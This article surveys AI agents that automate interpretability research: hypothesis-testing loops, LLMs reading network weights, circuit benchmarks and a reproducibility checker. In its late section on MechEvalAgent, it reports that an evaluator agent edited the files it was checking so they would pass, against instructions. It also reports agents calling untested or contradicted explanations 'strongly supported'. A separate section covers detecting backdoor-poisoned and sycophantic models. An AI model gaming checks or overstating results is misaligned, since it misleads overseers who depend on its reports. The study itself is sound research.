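The stronger models rarely made mistakes when forming hypotheses. One of the researchers compared hypotheses with the observations behind them. For each of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, 16 of 17 hypotheses followed fully from the observations and the other followed partly. Qwen more often added details that weren't in its observations.

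Most of the problems arose in testing. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest experiments, but nearly half of its code runs failed, so it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans often tested only part of the hypothesis. Typical coding errors across all four models were tensors of the wrong shape, incorrect library calls, and positions miscounted because of the extra token at the start of every sequence.

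For a system that runs unattended, Claude's kind of failure, a weak test, is worse than a crash. A crash leaves an error message, and a program can set aside every component whose test never finished. A weak test finishes normally and returns "support", which looks the same as that result from a strong test.

In a model that flags spam words, for example, one agent claimed that an MLP detects spam patterns by aggregating information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the MLP at spam positions and ablate one neuron, but neither experiment tests whether the MLP uses earlier tokens. Another agent hypothesised that an MLP "applies a non-linear transformation to each token", when the layer actually computed the length of the sequence. The hypothesis is true of practically every MLP layer, so no experiment could have refuted it.

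People also find it hard to judge whether an experiment tests a claim. The two human raters agreed much less on this question (κ = 0.37) than on the quality of descriptions (κ = 0.83), so Khan and colleagues don't use plan soundness as an official measure in their benchmark. The low agreement also makes the gaps between the models' planning scores rough, although two language models that scored all the plans put the four agents in the same order. A second agent that reviewed the first agent's experiments would have to make the same difficult judgement.

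### Right answers that nobody tested

Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE with parts of the loop removed. These are the percentages of tasks it described correctly.

| Model | Full loop | No observation | No validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Without validation, the scores fell by 1 to 14 percentage points. The drops for GPT-5.4 and Qwen are at most about three of the 84 tasks, which could be chance. The drops for Claude and Gemini are more convincing because they exceed the variation Khan and colleagues saw when they repeated runs on part of the benchmark. Even so, most of the correct answers were already correct before any test.

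Testing helps separate an agent's right hypotheses from its wrong ones, which its average accuracy can't do. Suppose an agent makes 100 hypotheses and 70 are right. A strong test that passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones accepts 63 + 3 = 66, of which 95% are right. A weak test that passes 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones accepts 63 + 24 = 87, of which 72% are right, barely more than the 70% before testing.

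Judging by the same numbers, a benchmark for validation should measure the share of "supported" hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. For someone who wants to drop human review, this figure is more useful than average accuracy, which depends mainly on how well the agent guesses.

Agents may not run such tests unless their workflow requires it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same Claude model and the same information but no prescribed workflow. It described 76.7% of the tasks correctly, the same share as HYVE, though its tags and component descriptions were worse. It intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

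Someone who saw only the task score would not have known that over half of the explanations were untested. A program can easily prevent this failure by searching the log for an intervention and rejecting any explanation that lacks one, but it can't as easily tell whether the intervention was a good one.

### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark models are small and were trained to contain a tidy mechanism. To test HYVE on an ordinary model, Khan and colleagues applied it to a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, as in "12+30+45=". Mamidanna and colleagues published the circuit in 2025, after the agents' training data reportedly ended, so the agents probably couldn't recall the answer. Haklay and colleagues found that such recall is a risk with better-known circuits.

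The ten components include five attention heads that carry the three numbers, A, B and C, to the last position. Khan and colleagues deliberately kept four later components that look important because converting their outputs directly into token scores gives the correct sum a high score, but the model still answers correctly without them. Three people rated the agents' descriptions.

| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
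| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini often mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause of it. The MLP in layer 31 shows how easy this mistake is to make. Removing this MLP lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%, yet its output adds 15.7 to the logit of the correct sum on average and almost nothing to that of a random number, which looks like strong evidence that it writes the answer. The output also adds nearly as much to the logits of A, B and C themselves, and to those of sums of two of them, as it does to the logit of the correct sum.

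Gemini had the best task and description scores on the benchmark and by far the worst here. Ten components from one circuit are too few to show which model is better, but the reversal is a reason not to choose an agent for real models based on its score on artificial ones.

Claude's work on head 1 in layer 16 shows the advantage of letting an agent choose its next experiment. Claude first hypothesised that the head is a main carrier of C, but removing it had no effect, so HYVE rejected the hypothesis. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup, and tested this by removing it together with the two heads that normally carry C. Accuracy was lower than with only those two removed (12% rather than 41% in Khan and colleagues' own measurements). Ablating components one at a time would have made the head seem irrelevant.

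The same problem could affect the reference answers. Khan and colleagues classified the MLPs in layers 29 and 31 as redundant after removing each by itself. If each can compensate for the loss of the other, or if a component outside the circuit compensates for them, "redundant" is an incomplete description. Researchers can settle such questions in a compiled model by checking the program it was compiled from. Llama has no such program, so an agent that correctly found an extra role for one of these layers could lose marks.

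### Reading the weights without running the network

HYVE learns about a component by running the model. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post from MIT's computer science laboratory, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can often tell what a small network does without running it. They gave Astra the raw weights of small networks as text, with no tools, and asked what the networks do. Astra concluded with 99% confidence, from 17,253 numbers, that one network had learned to play the video game Breakout. It identified all four game-playing networks.

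Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute began a replication the next day. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts. When the weights were shuffled, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so they had been using information in how the weights were arranged.

The LLMs mostly read the layout of the game. Each network's input is a 10 × 10 grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects and so on, and the prompt labels the channels. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) needed three lines of Python to turn the first layer into a heatmap on which a person can see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze. The pattern arises because training never changes the weights from a cell that is always empty, so they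 keep their small starting values while the weights from occupied cells grow.

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read more than layout by training networks on three other games and asking it about each one three times.

- In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time. But it thought the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to choose the "do nothing" action to whack it.
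- In a game about an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, Astra found the target on the bottom row but never noticed that the ship fires the bullets. It called the game Frogger in all three runs.
- In a shooting game, the player can't leave the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. One run worked this out. Astra reasoned that both actions had strong weights even though the player never moved up or down, so they must do something else. It gave this 64% confidence. The other runs took the targets for things to catch.

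Astra's reasoning about the shooting game is an example of a hypothesis that needs a test. A few simulated moves would have confirmed it, but the set-up didn't allow any.

Astra filled the gaps in its knowledge of the asteroid game with a familiar name, and Opus 5.5 seems to do something similar with image classifiers. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), researchers reordered the output categories before training. Opus still found how the outputs were grouped, but it was wrong about every pair of categories it interpreted, presumably because it assumed the usual order. Network size is another limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites work by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

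### Turning a network back into a program

Astra can also write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, which led Goworek and colleagues to a much stricter test of explanation. They gave Astra's network and the rules of the game to Opus 5.5 and a separate instance of Astra, and asked each to write a Python program equivalent to the network. The agents could analyse the weights with code but not run the network.

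Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two agents also agreed that two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Neither agent found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores. An explanation written as a program is easy to check because it makes an exact prediction for every input, without anyone having to interpret a label such as "ridiculous-to-introductory".

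This worked because the network was a program to begin with. Only about 4% of its weights are nonzero, and many of those are so large that units act as on/off switches. In a Breakout network trained in the normal way, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and their typical size is 0.08. Networks compiled by Tracr share this advantage, and InterpBench retrains them to remove it. Recovering an exact program from one of the retrained networks would therefore be more impressive.

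### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Goworek and colleagues then ran a test closer to a safety audit. They trained pairs of small language models with 190 million parameters, with one model in each pair poisoned to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. Astra had to identify the poisoned model by reading the weights as text, without running any code.

When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra picked the correct model in all ten runs, so an evaluation that checked only its choice would have given it 100%. But it never found the keyword. In each run it noticed that certain very rare tokens had trained embeddings in one model and untouched ones in the other, and wrongly concluded that these tokens were the trigger. Their embeddings had probably been trained because the gibberish consisted of tokens from the whole vocabulary.

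On models poisoned after their normal training, Astra was right in seven runs out of ten, and guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. It usually explained its choice by saying the model had learned to stop early, which was also wrong. In a harder test with small add-on networks called adapters, Astra picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 cases but never described what that adapter did. With adapters that misbehave only after a keyword, Astra performed at chance.

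Observing a model in operation seems to help agents. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) lists another of Takehi and colleagues' experiments, in which Astra had to spot a version of Gemma 3 270M that had become sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Astra failed in all four attempts using the weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs of models with a tool for examining attention.

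### Repairing a model

In the MIT experiment that drew the most attention, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra did this by writing Python programs and running the model, not by just looking at numbers. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the steps in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, and they resemble the steps in HYVE's loop.

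1. The prompt mentioned that Qwen might get stuck repeating itself. Astra read some of Qwen's answers and confirmed it.
2. Astra wrote short pairs of texts, with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction u in Qwen's activations that separates the two.
3. It chose places in the model to intervene and changed the output weights of the MLP layers there.

*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) gives the formula for the change. For a selected neuron with output vector w,

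w′ = w − 6(u · w)u.

If u has length 1, subtracting (u · w)u once would remove the part of w that points along u. Subtracting it six times leaves −5 times the original part, so a neuron that used to push Qwen towards repetition now pushes against it five times as hard. Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a form of steering whose strength depends on the current activations.

There is good evidence that Astra diagnosed the problem correctly. A Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), says that 93% of Qwen's answers hit the length limit before the edit and 33.1% did afterwards. The same approach did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. If the edit had added mathematical ability, there would be no reason for it to help only the model that loops.

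The evidence that the looping originates in u is weaker. *A Bias in Disguise* reports a different edit, found by gradient descent, that also stops the loops. It changes 4,096 weights in the first three layers but barely changes the activations' alignment with u, which is 0.206 instead of 0.214 in layer 15. Astra's edit lowers that alignment to 0.065. Since two interventions can fix the same fault in different ways, a successful repair doesn't validate an explanation of the fault's origin.

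In another MIT experiment, which is closer to ordinary circuit work, Astra used Python to find the attention heads that copy earlier text in small language models by multiplying weight matrices together. Goworek and colleagues note that this method is established and that the prompt hadn't mentioned it. They also cite Neel Nanda's view that Astra is surprisingly capable of "old school mechanistic interpretability research". According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University thinks such abilities probably emerged only because Astra's training included earlier experiments by people. If so, agents may do less well on mechanisms unlike those researchers have already described.

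*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested newer agents on a wider range of such work, with 42 tasks in reading, repairing and writing networks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.568 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.546 on the 38 tasks that both attempted. The agents could read small networks and write working controllers, but they couldn't repair language models or distinguish impossible edits from those that are only difficult. An agent working without supervision needs that last ability to decide when to stop looking for an answer and report that it has none.

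## Whether agreement with published human analyses shows that an agent is right

A model trained on ordinary text has no source program to check an explanation against, so researchers usually give the agent a circuit that people have already explained in print and see whether it reaches the same conclusions. Haklay and colleagues scored their agent against six published analyses, then examined what the scores had missed.

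### The agent and the six circuits

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It starts with 20 prompts for the task and a list of the circuit's components, so it doesn't have to find the components itself. Most of its evidence comes from three tools.

- The logit lens converts a component's output directly into token probabilities, which shows which tokens the component promotes.
- Activation patching tests a component's effect on the answer, using prompts that the agent can write itself.
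- Attention patterns show which earlier tokens a head reads from.

The agent's instructions require it to run patching experiments before it settles on an explanation. After it has described every component, a separate call to Claude groups the components by function, using only the descriptions and the evidence cited for them.

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups | Size of largest group |
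| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 4 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 4 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | 8 |
| Acronyms (complete "CE" for "Chief Executive Officer") | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 4 |
| Coloured objects (say what colour the pencil is) | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 11 |
| Entity tracking (say what is in box F) | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 40 |

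The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the best known of these. In the sentence about Mary and John, duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the same repetition in another way. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from "John", so that they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Negative name-mover heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Haklay and colleagues used 18 of the circuit's 26 heads, leaving out the backup name-mover heads.

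### Three measures of agreement

GPT-5 acts as the judge. Given one of the agent's explanations, it picks the published explanation from the same circuit that fits best. Haklay and colleagues calculate three scores from these choices and the agent's groups.

- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose explanations the judge matches to the right published group.
- **Cluster functionality accuracy** applies the same test to the agent's descriptions of its groups. For each group, it takes the share of members that really belong to the published group the judge picked, then averages these shares over the groups.
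- **Component assignment accuracy** ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that they overlap as much as possible, and counts the share of components that fall in matching groups.

Suppose that in the published analysis, heads 1, 2 and 3 copy a name and heads 4 and 5 suppress a name. The agent puts heads 1 and 2 in one group and heads 3, 4 and 5 in another, and describes the two functions correctly. Its cluster functionality accuracy is (2/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83, and its component assignment accuracy is 4/5 = 0.8.

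Because the judge chooses from a short list, some of the tasks are easy to score well on. An agent that gave every head in the entity-tracking circuit the largest group's description would be scored correct on 40 of 64, or 63%. In Greater-Than, one published group contains all the heads and the other contains all the MLPs, so an agent could reproduce the grouping by sorting components by type. Agreement on IOI is more informative because it has six or seven groups of similar size.

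### No gain from 6,382 tool calls

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent three times on each circuit and grouped the results of each run five times. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, though usually not perfectly.

For comparison, the researchers built a one-shot system on the same Claude model. It worked from a fixed set of results from all the tools on ten prompts, with the prompts for patching chosen at random. It did about as well as the agent.

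The scores measure only whether an explanation resembles a published one, and Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust that comparison. The scores therefore don't show that letting the agent choose its experiments was a waste of money, although they seem to suggest it.

### Errors in the published labels

In their 2024 analysis of the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, Tigges, Hanna, Yu and Biderman labelled head 6 in layer 2 a previous-token head, which should attend mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

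The 42% shows that the published label is a poor description of the head in general. It doesn't prove the label wrong for the IOI task, because a head can have one role on IOI prompts and behave differently elsewhere. An agent that reported the inconsistency would lose a mark that it would have earned by repeating "previous-token head".

The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem. The prompts used to study it list the contents of several boxes and then ask about one of them. The published analysis labels 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the right object and copy it to the output. Four of the eight *Pitfalls* researchers had co-written that analysis, so they were checking their own labels. *Pitfalls* ran three tests on each head, using 500 examples.

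| Head (layer, number) | Attends most to the right object | Output most strongly promotes a wrong object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15, 5 | 90% | 0% |
| 18, 3 | 89% | 2% |
| 29, 7 | 28% | 61% |
| 24, 5 | 17% | 66% |
| 14, 13 | 2% | 0% |

The label fits the first two heads well. Heads 29,7 and 24,5 promote an object from the wrong box in most cases, and head 14,13 hardly ever attends to the right object. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the right object in more than half of the examples.

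In the remaining test, they patched each head with its value from another prompt and counted how often the right object became at least one percentage point more likely. That should be rare if the head helps the model answer correctly. It happened in 3% to 18% of cases, so only a few of the heads regularly made the right object less likely. Many are probably weak or unreliable value fetchers. But a judge that has to choose among four published descriptions cannot credit a head for fetching the right object about a third of the time.

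### What a correct match leaves out

The scores also don't measure how a system reached its answer. On IOI, the agent tested whether its explanations held beyond the prompts it was given. It tried other verbs, sentences in which both people act, and sentences about organisations, such as "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The one-shot system can't run such checks, but it gets the same score if its final description is equally close to the published one.

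The agent concluded that head 9 in layer 9, a published name mover, finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, which is close to the published account. It added that the head works for human names but not for companies. This is a useful limit if it is true, but the published description doesn't mention it, so the match between the two accounts doesn't show whether the agent is right about it.

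The same report says that the head carries positional information, not the identity of a name. That is hard to reconcile with the agent's own logit-lens result, in which the head's output often gave more than 90% probability to the name it attended to. The report also says that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which no experiment had tested. When the judge matches the report to the name movers, additional claims don't affect the score, whether they are right or wrong.

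### Reciting the circuit from memory

The IOI circuit has been public since 2022, so a language model may have learned the answer in training. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 one example sentence and asked it to describe the circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. It listed the heads by layer and number and gave each group's role.

The printed answer puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right group. It leaves out the two negative name movers, lists one previous-token head again as a duplicate-token head, and adds a head that isn't among the 18. The judge, GPT-5, also recalled parts of the circuit, but less accurately.

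The agent's ordinary output would not have revealed this. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, although the one-shot system's description of head 9 in layer 9 contained the phrase "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published analysis perfectly, so an imperfect score is not evidence that a model doesn't know the answer.

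Claude can also describe a circuit that it doesn't remember. Asked about entity tracking, it said it had no confirmed information about such a circuit, then reasoned that early heads would link each object to its box, later heads would find the box in the question, and the last heads would copy the object to the output. This broadly matches the published account. A simple task can be solved in only a few ways, so a model that has read about similar circuits can often guess the right one.

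Khan and colleagues avoided famous circuits in their benchmark, which makes an agent less likely to recall published analyses but doesn't reduce informed guessing. A guessing baseline would help with both problems. Researchers would give the model the task and the component's position in the network, withhold all experimental results, and score its answer. Only improvement over that score could count as evidence of successful investigation.

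### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its evidence on IOI, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the evidence with noise. For each tool result, they made a scrambled copy by shuffling its numbers, for example by assigning the logit-lens probabilities to the wrong tokens. The system then received

(1 − α) × original result + α × scrambled result,

where α ranged from 0 (all real) to 1 (all scrambled). If Claude was only reciting, its accuracy should have stayed high even at α = 1.

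Accuracy changed little for either the agent or the one-shot system up to an α of 0.7, but fell substantially for both above that. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds gave similar results.

The high-noise result rules out pure recitation. In the low-noise result, Claude may have been filling in damaged evidence from memory, or the evidence may still have been clear enough to read. Suppose the logit lens originally gives "Mary" 90%, and shuffling moves that 90% to an unrelated word such as "harbour". At α = 0.7, the system is shown "harbour" at 63% and "Mary" at 27%. On the next prompt, the unrelated word will probably be different, but the right name will again be near the top. Over ten prompts, a careful reader with no memory of the circuit could find the pattern. At α = 0.9 the right name is down to 9%, and at α = 1 it can't be distinguished from the noise.

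A more direct test would swap the heads' numbers, so that a name mover's results appear under the number of a duplicate-token head and vice versa. Claude's explanations would match the results if it was reading the evidence, and the head numbers if it was remembering the paper. Running the noise test on a circuit too recent for Claude to have read about would also show how much of its resistance to noise depends on memory.

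### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on a published human analysis. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. A good grouping should therefore put interchangeable heads together.

An attention head has two sets of weights that can be swapped separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the OV weights determine what it copies from them. For each swap, Haklay and colleagues compare the next-token probabilities before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

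dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

Suppose the model gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%, and swapping the KQ weights of heads A and B changes this to 70% and 30%. With natural logarithms, √JSD is about 0.08. If swapping their OV weights gives 0.12, the distance between A and B is 0.10.

The silhouette score, which Arora and colleagues also used for ADAG's clusters, then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

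s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads.

We can add two more heads, C and D, which are 0.20 apart and each 0.40 from both A and B. If the agent groups A with B and C with D, head A has a = 0.10 and b = 0.40, so s = 0.75. B also scores 0.75, C and D each score 0.50, and the average is 0.63. If the agent groups A with C and B with D, the average is −0.31. We can tell from these scores that the first grouping is better without knowing what the heads do.

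These are the scores on real circuits, based on 40 examples per task. The random groupings have the same group sizes as the systems' groupings.

| Task | Random | Published groups | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
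| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, so their groups reflect real differences among the heads. On GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and on entity tracking, their groups fell well short of matching the human ones. The agent again had no consistent advantage over the one-shot system. The table omits Greater-Than because the test covers only attention heads, and all the heads in that circuit belong to a single published group.

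Silhouette scores varied widely between runs. The agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, nearly twice the published grouping's 0.16, but its average was slightly below zero. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the silhouette to pick the most coherent of several runs. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouettes also tended to agree more with the human ones. The rank correlation was strongest for IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.74. For IOI in Pythia-160M it was 0.03, so picking the run with the highest silhouette would not have improved agreement with the published groups. Four of the seven published groups for that model contain a single head, and a measure of similarity within groups is of little use for those.

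The human groups' low score of 0.02 on coloured objects could mean that people grouped the heads badly, or that swapping weights is a poor test of whether these heads have the same function. Each head learned to read the residual stream at its own layer, so two heads with the same function could fail when they are swapped because neither can read its new input. The test can also make heads with different functions look alike, since swapping two heads that barely affect the output will change little.

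The swap test also can't show whether a label's wording is correct. If the agent grouped the IOI heads perfectly but described the name movers as suppressing names and the negative name movers as copying them, the silhouette score would be the same as with the correct descriptions. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

### Comparing what the answers do

Another way to avoid comparing words is to have an agent choose a component and then measure how that component behaves. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten newer agents like this. Each agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and searches 131,072 sparse autoencoder features at one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that represents it best. It writes its own test passages and submits one feature. The benchmark compares this feature with one that experts chose, on three measures:

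- how high the feature ranks among all the features active on texts that fit the concept
- how well its activation separates those texts from similar ones that don't fit
- how much steering with it brings the concept into the model's output, according to a GPT-4o judge.

On 20 concepts, the best agents came close to the experts at separating texts (92.9 for Kimi K3 against 98.9) but not at steering (31.5 for Grok 4.6 against 57.8). The steering comparison isn't quite even, because the benchmark adjusts the strength of an agent's feature to limit broken output but uses a preset strength for the expert's feature.

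An agent can disagree with the experts here and still do well. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a different feature from theirs. It separated the texts perfectly, as theirs did, and scored slightly higher on steering (88.8 against 85.0). Checking only whether it matched the experts' feature would have marked it wrong. Its real weakness was low activation, which gave it a rank score of 4 out of 200, where 100 equals the expert.

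Tan and colleagues also looked at how the agents made their choices. When testing candidates for the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a feature that activated at 32.9 on sentences about cats but at 44.0 on "Copycat killer". It concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat", and rejected it. For Portuguese, the same model wrote a sensible set of matched sentences but misread the results, submitting a feature that had activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Steering with the feature produced no Portuguese, which exposed the mistake.

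### Rerunning the study

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. An agent's code and data allow a direct check of reproducibility. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which uses Claude Code to do this. It also checks whether a study's evidence supports its conclusions, even when no published answer exists.

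MechEvalAgent goes through a checklist of yes-or-no questions in three areas.

1. **Coherence.** Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Did the study follow its plan? Are the effects large enough to matter, and does it report error bars or significance tests?
2. **Reproducibility.** Does the code run and calculate what it is supposed to? A fresh session repeats the study from the plan and code without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent then checks whether the new results are within 5% of the old ones.
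3. **Generalisability.** Does the finding hold for at least one new example and one other model? The agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable case.

Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 studies. An AI agent carried out 20 of them, half replicating published work and half exploring open questions, and people wrote the other ten. One human expert also reviewed each study with the same checklist.

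In the most relevant case, a replication of the IOI circuit, the agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the published hypothesis. But when the agent tested its circuit alone, the circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so it slightly favored the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have relied on memory of the published work. A judge that compared only the agent's conclusion with the literature would have marked it correct.

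In a study of how a model recognises unanswerable questions, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. In a third case, a report on the acronym task gave a correlation of 0.66, and the rerun on the full data got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which nobody could have learned from the report.

MechEvalAgent's answers matched those of the human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and reported 51 that they had not. When Bai and colleagues prevented it from running code, or gave it only the final report, agreement fell to about 45% on average, and it marked studies as failing too readily. The human reviews took 2.2 hours on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to review a study by an agent and about an hour to review one by people.

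Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, but a study could fail even if its findings were right. The checklist also penalises repeated blocks of code, and a study failed a check if any of three runs of MechEvalAgent failed it. Counting a failure in any run probably also inflates the 51 extra failures, some of which came from different readings of the checklist. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's assessments at more than 4.7 out of 5, but they were themselves among the researchers. A clearer result is that none of the AI agent's 20 studies passed the check for error bars or significance tests, compared with 60% of those by people.

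In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes. The evaluator also tended to resolve unclear cases in the study's favour.

Rerunning a weak experiment doesn't fix its weaknesses. A second agent could repeat HYVE's test of the running-fraction head and get the same numbers as the report, but the description of the head would still be wrong.

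## What human reviewers still do, and how to use their time

Human reviewers found many of the errors described so far, even in systems that their developers call automated. Reviewers mostly work before a system starts and after it finishes, so a description of the method can easily leave them out.

### Where people remain

| Work | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing tasks and settings | Arora and colleagues set ADAG's number of clusters. Patel and colleagues wrote the rules for which Wikipedia snippets to use. |
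| Certifying the judge | Khan and colleagues had two people rate a sample of HYVE's explanations and compared their ratings with the model judges'. |
| Inspecting failures | Patel and colleagues read the three capitals graphs that had no group for the state or country. Khan and colleagues read Claude Code's logs to see which explanations it had tested. |
| Deciding what to report | Arora and colleagues highlighted five of 20 clusters in the medical experiment. |

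Arora and colleagues write that ADAG's capitals results match an earlier manual analysis, "without any human needed in the loop at all". This is true of the run itself, since nobody edited a label between the prompts and the finished graph. But people had picked a task whose circuit they already knew and had chosen the number of clusters. After the run, they decided which ablations were notable. They also judged the labels accurate, which is a form of review.

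The researchers' medical experiment needed more interpretation. In the text, they call the "urgent medication reminders" cluster "medical pronouns". They suggest that it handles general instruction-following, which neither name conveys.

Human reviewers also do more mundane work, such as matching related words. When Patel and colleagues automatically searched the group names in the capitals task, the search didn't connect "Portuguese" with "Portugal", so a person had to make the connection.

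### Checking the judges of HYVE

To find out whether GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were reliable judges of HYVE's explanations, Khan and colleagues chose ten of the 84 tasks, which had 17 components in total. HYVE described each component with each of its four language models, and two people independently rated the resulting 68 descriptions. The raters saw them in random order and didn't know which model had written each one.

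Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters would agree on 40% of items by chance and actually agree on 86%, κ is 0.46/0.60, or 0.77.

| Agreement (κ) | Component descriptions | Task descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between the two people | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Between the people and the model judges | 0.76 | 0.80 |

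On components, the models agreed with the people almost as well as the people agreed with each other. Khan and colleagues count the lower score in each pair because they consider it worse to credit a wrong mechanism than to undervalue an incomplete one. This rule also limits the effect of any bias a judge has towards its own writing, which was a risk because GPT-5.4 and Gemini had written half the explanations they were judging in this sample.

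The check is good evidence that the judges could score this benchmark, but the 68 descriptions cover only 17 components, so they provide less information than descriptions of 68 different components would. κ also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so anyone who plans to accept labels automatically needs to measure separately how often the judge passes descriptions that people reject.

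The judges also had a reference text, and they decided whether another text matched it. People confirmed that they did this well. An unexplained circuit has no reference text, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the same models could recognise a correct explanation. For the addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, Khan and colleagues relied on human raters instead.

### Two interesting graphs out of 1,000

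Patel and colleagues instead used a model judge to choose which graphs a person should read. They started with unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and kept those where Gemma-2-2B's most likely next word was correct, had a probability of at most 80%, and carried some meaning, unlike words such as "the". Only a few percent passed.

The pipeline then annotated 1,000 graphs. GPT-5.4 read each graph's prompt, prediction, group names and a sample of its feature descriptions, then scored the graph from 1 to 10 on each of five qualities: a hidden intermediate step, several answers computed in parallel, abstract concepts, an unexpected mechanism, and anything else worth noting. It had to justify each score by citing specific groups. Patel and colleagues used the scores to select ten graphs, read them, and found two interesting.

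- The first prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest that it was planning ahead.
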